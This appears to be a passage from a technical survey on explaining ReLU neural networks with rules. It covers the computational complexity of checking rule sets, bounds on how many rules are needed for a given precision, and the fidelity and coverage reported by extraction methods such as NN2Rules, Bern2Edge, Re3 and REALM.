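If S has no solution, the premise holds everywhere and the rule permits only the constant 0. If S has a solution, the rule doesn't restrict the output at any input that rounds to that solution. For the formula above, these are the inputs with x1 ≤ ½ and x2 > ½. Adding a small tent function to the constant 0 in this region gives a second network that obeys the rule. So the rule is exhaustive, under either reading of the word, exactly when S has no solution.

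Under the pointwise reading, exhaustiveness is also in co-NP, so it is co-NP-complete. It fails when the rules permit two different outputs, y and y′, for the same input x. To disprove exhaustiveness, we list which inequalities in the premises hold at x, which inequalities in the conclusions hold at y and at y′, and one coordinate in which y is larger than y′ (swapping their names if necessary). We can check directly from this list that no rule excludes either output, and use a linear programme to test whether x, y and y′ with these properties exist.

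For example, the three rules for ReLU(x) from earlier fail at x = 0.5, where they permit both 0.2 and 0.7.

This argument does not cover whether a set is uniquely determining, because a set can be uniquely determining without being pointwise exhaustive. The earlier rule about x ≠ 0 is an example.

### Sorting the questions by their quantifiers

Wurm's 2026 paper explains why the same kind of disproof keeps working. He writes a network as a logical formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and comparison. A hidden unit with weighted sum z and output y is written as "z > 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". The formula for the whole network is about as long as the network's description.

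A property of the network then becomes a sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is". Sontag proved in 1985 that the number of alternations between the two determines how hard such sentences are to decide in general. A rule is correct if its premise implies its conclusion for every x. A rule set is pointwise exhaustive if y = y′ for every x and every two permitted outputs y and y′. Both conditions use only "for every", so checking them is in co-NP.

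Each alternation between "there is" and "for every" moves a question up one level in the polynomial hierarchy. In backdoor detection, one of Wurm's examples, the question is whether some small patch of pixel values forces a chosen class for every image containing it. This amounts to asking whether there is a true rule of the form "if these pixels have these values, then class j". With finitely many possible pixel values, the question is complete for the complexity class Σ2P, whose questions have the form "is there a y such that, for every x, …?". Deciding whether such a rule exists therefore seems harder than verifying one.

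Consistency does not fit the scheme, because checking it means deciding whether a network satisfying the rules exists. The weights are then unknown, and the formula must multiply them by unit outputs, which are also unknown. Wurm shows the effect of unknown weights in networks without ReLU, whose units output their weighted sums. Verification takes polynomial time if the weights are fixed. If they may vary within small ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights and input gives a specified output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

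### How large a network may have to be

Knowing that a rule set is consistent also doesn't tell us how large a network must be to obey it. Wurm (2025) asks whether every consistent set of M-of-N rules has a polynomial-size network that obeys it, and whether consistency would then be in Σ2P. A small enough network could serve as the "y" in the definition of that class, and the remaining step would be ordinary verification that the network obeys the rules. Wurm's 2026 paper doesn't answer this.

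A different reduction suggests that no polynomial bound exists, at least for networks with several outputs. Take a formula with two sets of variables, and ask whether for every choice of the x variables there is a choice of the y variables that makes it true. A small example is "x or y, and not x or not y". We turn each clause into a rule about the network's output y:

- if x ≤ 0, then y > ½
- if x ≥ 1, then y ≤ ½

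The network clip(1 − x) satisfies both. With more x variables, we also require in every premise that each input be at most 0 or at least 1. Inputs that represent different truth assignments then differ by at least 1 in some coordinate. No rule applies between them, so a network can change gradually from one output to another. The rules are therefore consistent exactly when every choice of x has a suitable y.

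Questions of this "for every x, is there a y" form make up the class Π2P, and the question about formulas is complete for it. So checking consistency is Π2P-hard, which is probably a stronger result than co-NP-hardness. If every consistent rule set had a network that obeys it and whose description, including the weights, has polynomial length, consistency would also be in Σ2P. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

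For value rules, consistency and pointwise exhaustiveness together are easier to check than consistency alone, because any network that obeys a set with both properties is constant. A set has both properties exactly when the rules permit some output c at x = 0, never permit two outputs at the same input, and do not exclude c at any input. A permitted c is a short proof of the first condition, and if either of the others fails, there is a short proof that it fails. When all three conditions hold, the smallest network that obeys the set has no hidden units, since it only has to output c.

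## What a rule-based explanation can claim

A finite set of value rules cannot fully determine the output of a non-constant network, but on a bounded range of inputs, such a set can narrow the output to any precision we choose. The number of rules needed depends on that precision, the number of inputs and what the rules' premises may contain.

### How close value rules can come

Suppose the outputs that the rules permit at each input fit in an interval of length w. As before, the premises sort the inputs into classes, and the rules permit the same outputs at every input in a class. The network's outputs on each class therefore also fit in an interval of length w. A continuous network on a connected set of inputs takes every value between its lowest and highest outputs, so if those are r apart, the intervals must cover a range of length r. This requires at least r/w classes.

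For inputs from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) takes every value from 0 to 1, so a width of 0.01 requires at least 100 classes. The hundred slices in the earlier example, such as "if 0.50 ≤ x ≤ 0.51, then 0.50 ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.51", achieve this width. The single affine rule "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then N(x) = x" is exact.

A list can have far fewer rules than classes, because k rules can separate up to 2^k classes. For example, suppose x is in [0, 1) and written in binary. For each of the first seven digits after the point, we state two rules: if that digit of x is 1, then N(x) is also in [0, 1) and has a 1 in the same place, and likewise for 0. These 14 rules determine the first seven digits of the output, so they confine it to a width of 1/128. But the rules are long, since "the seventh digit is 1" stands for 64 separate intervals. If the conclusions are inequalities, no such encoding can reduce the number of thresholds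 they need. If the thresholds leave a gap longer than w within the network's range, an output in the gap could move anywhere inside it without breaking a rule. The thresholds must therefore cut the range into pieces no longer than w, which takes at least r/w − 1 of them, or 99 for ReLU(x).

Dividing the input space into boxes gives an upper bound on the number of rules needed to confine the output to ranges of width at most w. Suppose each of the n inputs runs from 0 to 1, and the output changes by at most L·d when no input changes by more than d. (For a ReLU network with one output, L can be the largest sum of absolute slopes in any linear region.) If each side of the input cube is cut into L/w equal slices, rounded up, no input varies by more than w/L within a box, so the output varies by at most w. One rule per box can then state the output's lowest and highest values. This takes about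 (L/w)^n rules, or 10^10 for ten inputs with L = 1 and w = 0.1.

The lower bound for the same case is at most ten classes, and a single network can reach both extremes, depending on the type of premise. Let N(x) be the average of the ten inputs, for which L = 1. With oblique premises, ten rules are enough, such as "if the average of the inputs is between 0.3 and 0.4, then N(x) is between 0.3 and 0.4". Single-variable thresholds can only describe boxes. The average varies across a box by the mean length of its sides, so keeping N(x) within an interval of width 0.1 requires a mean side length of at most 0.1. The volume of such a box, the product of its ten side lengths, is then at most 0.1^10, or one ten-billionth of the cube, so covering the cube takes at least 10^10 boxes.

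If a ReLU network has one output with a range of length r, then r/w oblique rules (rounded up) are enough to determine the output to within w. We divide the range into bands of width w, and the premise of each rule describes all the inputs whose output lies in one band. These sets of inputs are semilinear because the network has finitely many linear pieces. But each premise may have to list a part of every linear region, so even a few rules can take a lot of text to write out.

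If a network's output is unbounded on the inputs the rules must cover, no finite set of rules can have each rule confine the output to an interval of some fixed width. Finitely many such intervals cover only a bounded set of outputs. For N(x) = ReLU(x) on the whole real line, even a width of a million is impossible, because at least one rule must leave the output unbounded, as in "if x ≥ 1000, then N(x) ≥ 1000". A claim about precision must therefore state the range of inputs it applies to.

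### What fidelity and coverage measure

Extraction studies rarely report a width. They usually report fidelity and coverage, both measured on test data.

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts oblique rules from networks whose activation functions are learned polynomials instead of ReLUs. On two-class telescope data, its lists of 24 to 46 rules had a fidelity of 91.8% to 94.6%. The paper quotes a fidelity of about 89% for three earlier methods, which produced hundreds or thousands of rules. On census data, its rules covered 77.6% to 95.8% of the test examples, and a small decision tree classified the rest.

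In these experiments, the method could accept a rule if its label was right for at least 85% of the training examples it covered. A rule such as "If these conditions hold, then class 1" is therefore a claim about most cases. In Wurm's sense, the rule is false if the network gives a different label to even one input that meets the conditions.

Coverage also depends on where the data come from. Gamal El-Din and colleagues used Californian data to extract rules for predicting income, then applied the rules to data from Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia. Coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.8%, and accuracy on the covered examples fell from 80.3% to 76.4%.

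Some studies report only accuracy, which constrains fidelity loosely. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie approximate a network with a decision tree and turn the tree's paths into rules, which they warn against reading as an exact representation of the network. For breast cancer diagnosis, the network was 94% accurate and a selection of four rules was 92% accurate. Since the network errs on 6% of the examples and the rules on 8%, both are right on at least 86%, which is the lower bound on fidelity. The upper bound is 98%, because the accuracies differ by two points. For diabetes, the network was 77% accurate and eight rules were 73% accurate, so fidelity could be anywhere from 50% to 96%.

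A rule list can also have high fidelity on test data and still leave large gaps. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) convert small ReLU classifiers with categorical inputs into rule lists that give the network's label for every possible input. For a census data set with nine features, the full list has 12,802 rules for the positive class. They also tested a shorter list that kept only the 553 rules that apply to at least one training example and labeled all other inputs negative. It agreed with the network on 99.2% of the test data.

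The short list does much worse on the input space as a whole. The features allow 108,864 combinations of values. The rules do not overlap, so each of the 12,249 deleted rules covers at least one combination that no other rule covers. The network labels these combinations positive and the short list labels them negative, so the short list is wrong about the network on at least 11% of all possible inputs. Many of these combinations may be rare or describe nobody, but a claim about the network's behaviour on every input has to include them.

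The rules can also disagree with the network on the cases that matter most. For nursery school applications, Lal and Mithal's shortened list agreed with the network on 98.5% of the test data, but on only 53.1% of the examples that the network got wrong. Someone who consulted these rules to find out why the network made an error would get a different label from the network's almost half the time.

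Perfect agreement on a test set would not settle the matter either. If the rules and the network disagreed on 1% of the population the test examples come from, a random sample of 300 would still show no disagreement about 5% of the time. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty, but only for that population. Because a test set is finite, we can always find a small box that contains no test points and in which the network is not constant. Wurm's rival, built in that box, matches the network on every test point, so any rule set has the same measured fidelity to both.

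Another line of work proves each rule correct but does not try to cover every input. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose current values guarantee the current label, whatever values the other features take. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that gives label 1 if x3 is 1 or if x1 and x2 are both 1. At the input (1, 0, 0) the label is 0, and the explanation is the rule "if x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, then label 0".

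Rules can also guarantee a different label. For example, the rule "if x1 stays 1 and x2 becomes 1, then label 1" holds whatever x3 is. Such rules have been computed for ReLU networks and for ensembles of decision trees. They generally required no more changes to the input than popular counterfactual methods, which return a single altered input. Each rule is true for every input it covers, which no measured fidelity can establish, but it does not determine the label of any other input.

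A proof about extracted rules does not automatically apply to the network behind them. On the telescope data, Gamal El-Din and colleagues considered noise of up to 5% of each feature's standard deviation. They could prove that the label would not change for 42.7% of the test points they examined when using the rules, but for only 16.0% when using the network. The higher figure is useful if the rules replace the network, as they do in this system, but it would be misleading in an explanation of the network.

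### Reading exact affine rules

An exact affine rule gives the network's output everywhere the rule applies, and its formula shows the effect of each input. For the earlier network ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1) at the input (2, −3), the rule is "if x1 > 1 and x2 ≤ 0, then N(x) = x1 − 1". Raising x1 by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and small changes to x2 have no effect.

Re3, the method of Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, explains one input at a time. It computes the formula for that input's activation region without listing the formulas for other regions, then multiplies each coefficient by the input's value for that feature to get the feature's contribution to the score. The result is always the same for the same network and input. This is not true of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate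 each feature's influence from the network's outputs on altered inputs. When Barua and colleagues repeated the analysis of a spam filter with 50 random seeds, the rank correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP.

Monke and colleagues calculate feature importances from their converted trees for a single input, a region or a whole data set, and see these as the readable product of the conversion. In test cases with a known correct answer, only their importances matched it, and the gap between their method and others such as LIME and SHAP widened as the cases became more complex. They concede that "importance" has several meanings and that such a comparison may favour the meaning its designers prefer.

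The choice of meaning matters even for a single exact formula. In x1 − 1, the contribution of x1 at x1 = 2 is 2. If we measure the same input from 2 instead of 0, with t = x1 − 2, the formula becomes t + 1 and the contribution is 0. The coefficient is 1 in both cases. Coefficients are therefore a property of the network once we fix the units, but contributions also depend on where we put zero. Barua and colleagues standardise their inputs, so their zero is the average training example. They also use the slope of the softmax function at the input to convert contributions to the scores into contributions to the probabilities. Softmax is curved, so this conversion, unlike the formula for the score, is accurate only for small changes.

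A more serious limitation is that each formula is valid only in its own region. In the example, x2 has no effect until it reaches 0, and from then on it has as much effect as x1. For iris flowers and a network with three hidden layers, Barua and colleagues estimated the median distance from a test input to the nearest boundary at 0.109 standardised units, and found that only 6.7% of inputs could move by 0.5 without crossing one. These distances are rough because, for units after the first layer, the distance formula measures how far the previous layer's outputs would have to move, not how far the input would.

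Collecting the formulas into a complete list does not make them easier to read. The spam filter has 57 inputs, hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, and two output scores, for a total of 1,110 weights and biases. The premise of an affine rule can need one inequality per hidden unit, each with 57 coefficients and a constant. Together with the two formulas in the conclusion, one rule can contain 1,740 numbers, more than the whole network. The training emails alone fell into 1,981 activation regions.

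Even that list would miss much of what the filter does on new emails. The test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. For handwritten digits, there was almost one region per image. A rule that applies to a single known input is exact, but it gives little information about how the network treats digits in general.

### Merging regions into fewer rules

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, accept some error in exchange for a list of 10 to 150 linear models. For tabular data, they start with a "teacher", a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and train a "student" with a single hidden layer of 256 units to imitate it. The student has far fewer possible activation patterns than the teacher. They then group similar patterns into "regimes", each a union of the student's activation regions, and fit one linear model per regime. A prediction is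 a weighted average of these models, in which one model usually has nearly all the weight.

The following table compares errors against the true values, averaged over five runs. Bike Sharing covers hourly bicycle rentals, California Housing covers house prices, and Covertype covers forest types. RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and lower is better. AUC measures how well the scores separate the classes, and 1 is perfect.

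| Data set | Regimes | Teacher | Student | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing (RMSE) | 50 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| California Housing (RMSE) | 150 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Covertype (AUC) | 30 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

REALM outperformed the other interpretable models in the comparison. For example, a single linear model with automatic feature selection had an error of 203.5 on Bike Sharing. The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from replacing many exact formulas with one approximate formula per regime.

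These figures measure accuracy, not agreement with the teacher, but they give a lower limit on the disagreement. REALM's error is the teacher's error plus the difference between the two predictions, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. On Bike Sharing, the root mean square difference is therefore at least 142.3 − 89.5, or about 53 rentals an hour. That is a large gap for an explanation of the teacher, though REALM may be a good model to use in the teacher's place.

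One test by Cheng and colleagues bears directly on the choice between value rules and affine rules. They replaced each regime's linear model with a constant, either the regime's average output or its class frequencies. Predictions got worse on all six data sets, three of them image sets. When the number of regions is limited, a formula in x captures much that a constant cannot.

The result is shorter than an exact list, but not always easy to read. In the largest regime, the linear model kept an average of 17.3 of 19 features for Bike Sharing and all 54 for Covertype. To explain why an input belongs to a regime, a separate linear classifier predicts the regime from the input. Its predictions are almost perfect for Covertype, but its AUC is only 0.738 for the 150 regimes of California Housing, so its explanations there are often wrong. In a variant, this classifier assigns the regime, so the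 explanation is correct by construction. Performance was at most 1.6% worse, and slightly better on two data sets. On images, both the classifier and the linear models use features the student has learned, which are harder to interpret than pixels or named quantities.

### Saying what the rules cover

Anyone who explains a network with rules should state which output the rules describe, which inputs they hold for, what kind of rules they are, and what error or gap remains. The methods in this section differ on all four points.

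| Source | Output | Inputs | Rules | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lal and Mithal, full list | label | every combination of categories | propositional | the score |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | label | all inputs with the stated feature values | propositional | all other inputs |
| Monke and colleagues, tree built from data | score | activation patterns that occur in the data | affine | all other patterns |
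| Barua and colleagues | score | one activation region | affine | all other regions |
| Cheng and colleagues | score or class probabilities | all, approximately | one linear model per regime | an error with no stated limit |
| Gamal El-Din and colleagues | label | those that some rule covers, approximately | oblique | uncovered inputs, and 5% to 8% disagreement on the telescope data |

A rule-based explanation also needs a description of its remaining error, which can be a worst case or an average. "At most 0.01 for every input from 0 to 1" is a worst case, so a single input can refute it. This claim is a set of value rules about the network, and a verifier can in principle prove it using the computation described in the previous section. "1% disagreement on the test set" is an average over a sample, which no single input can refute. Checking it takes only a run through the data, but anyone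 who relies on it also has to know how those data were chosen.
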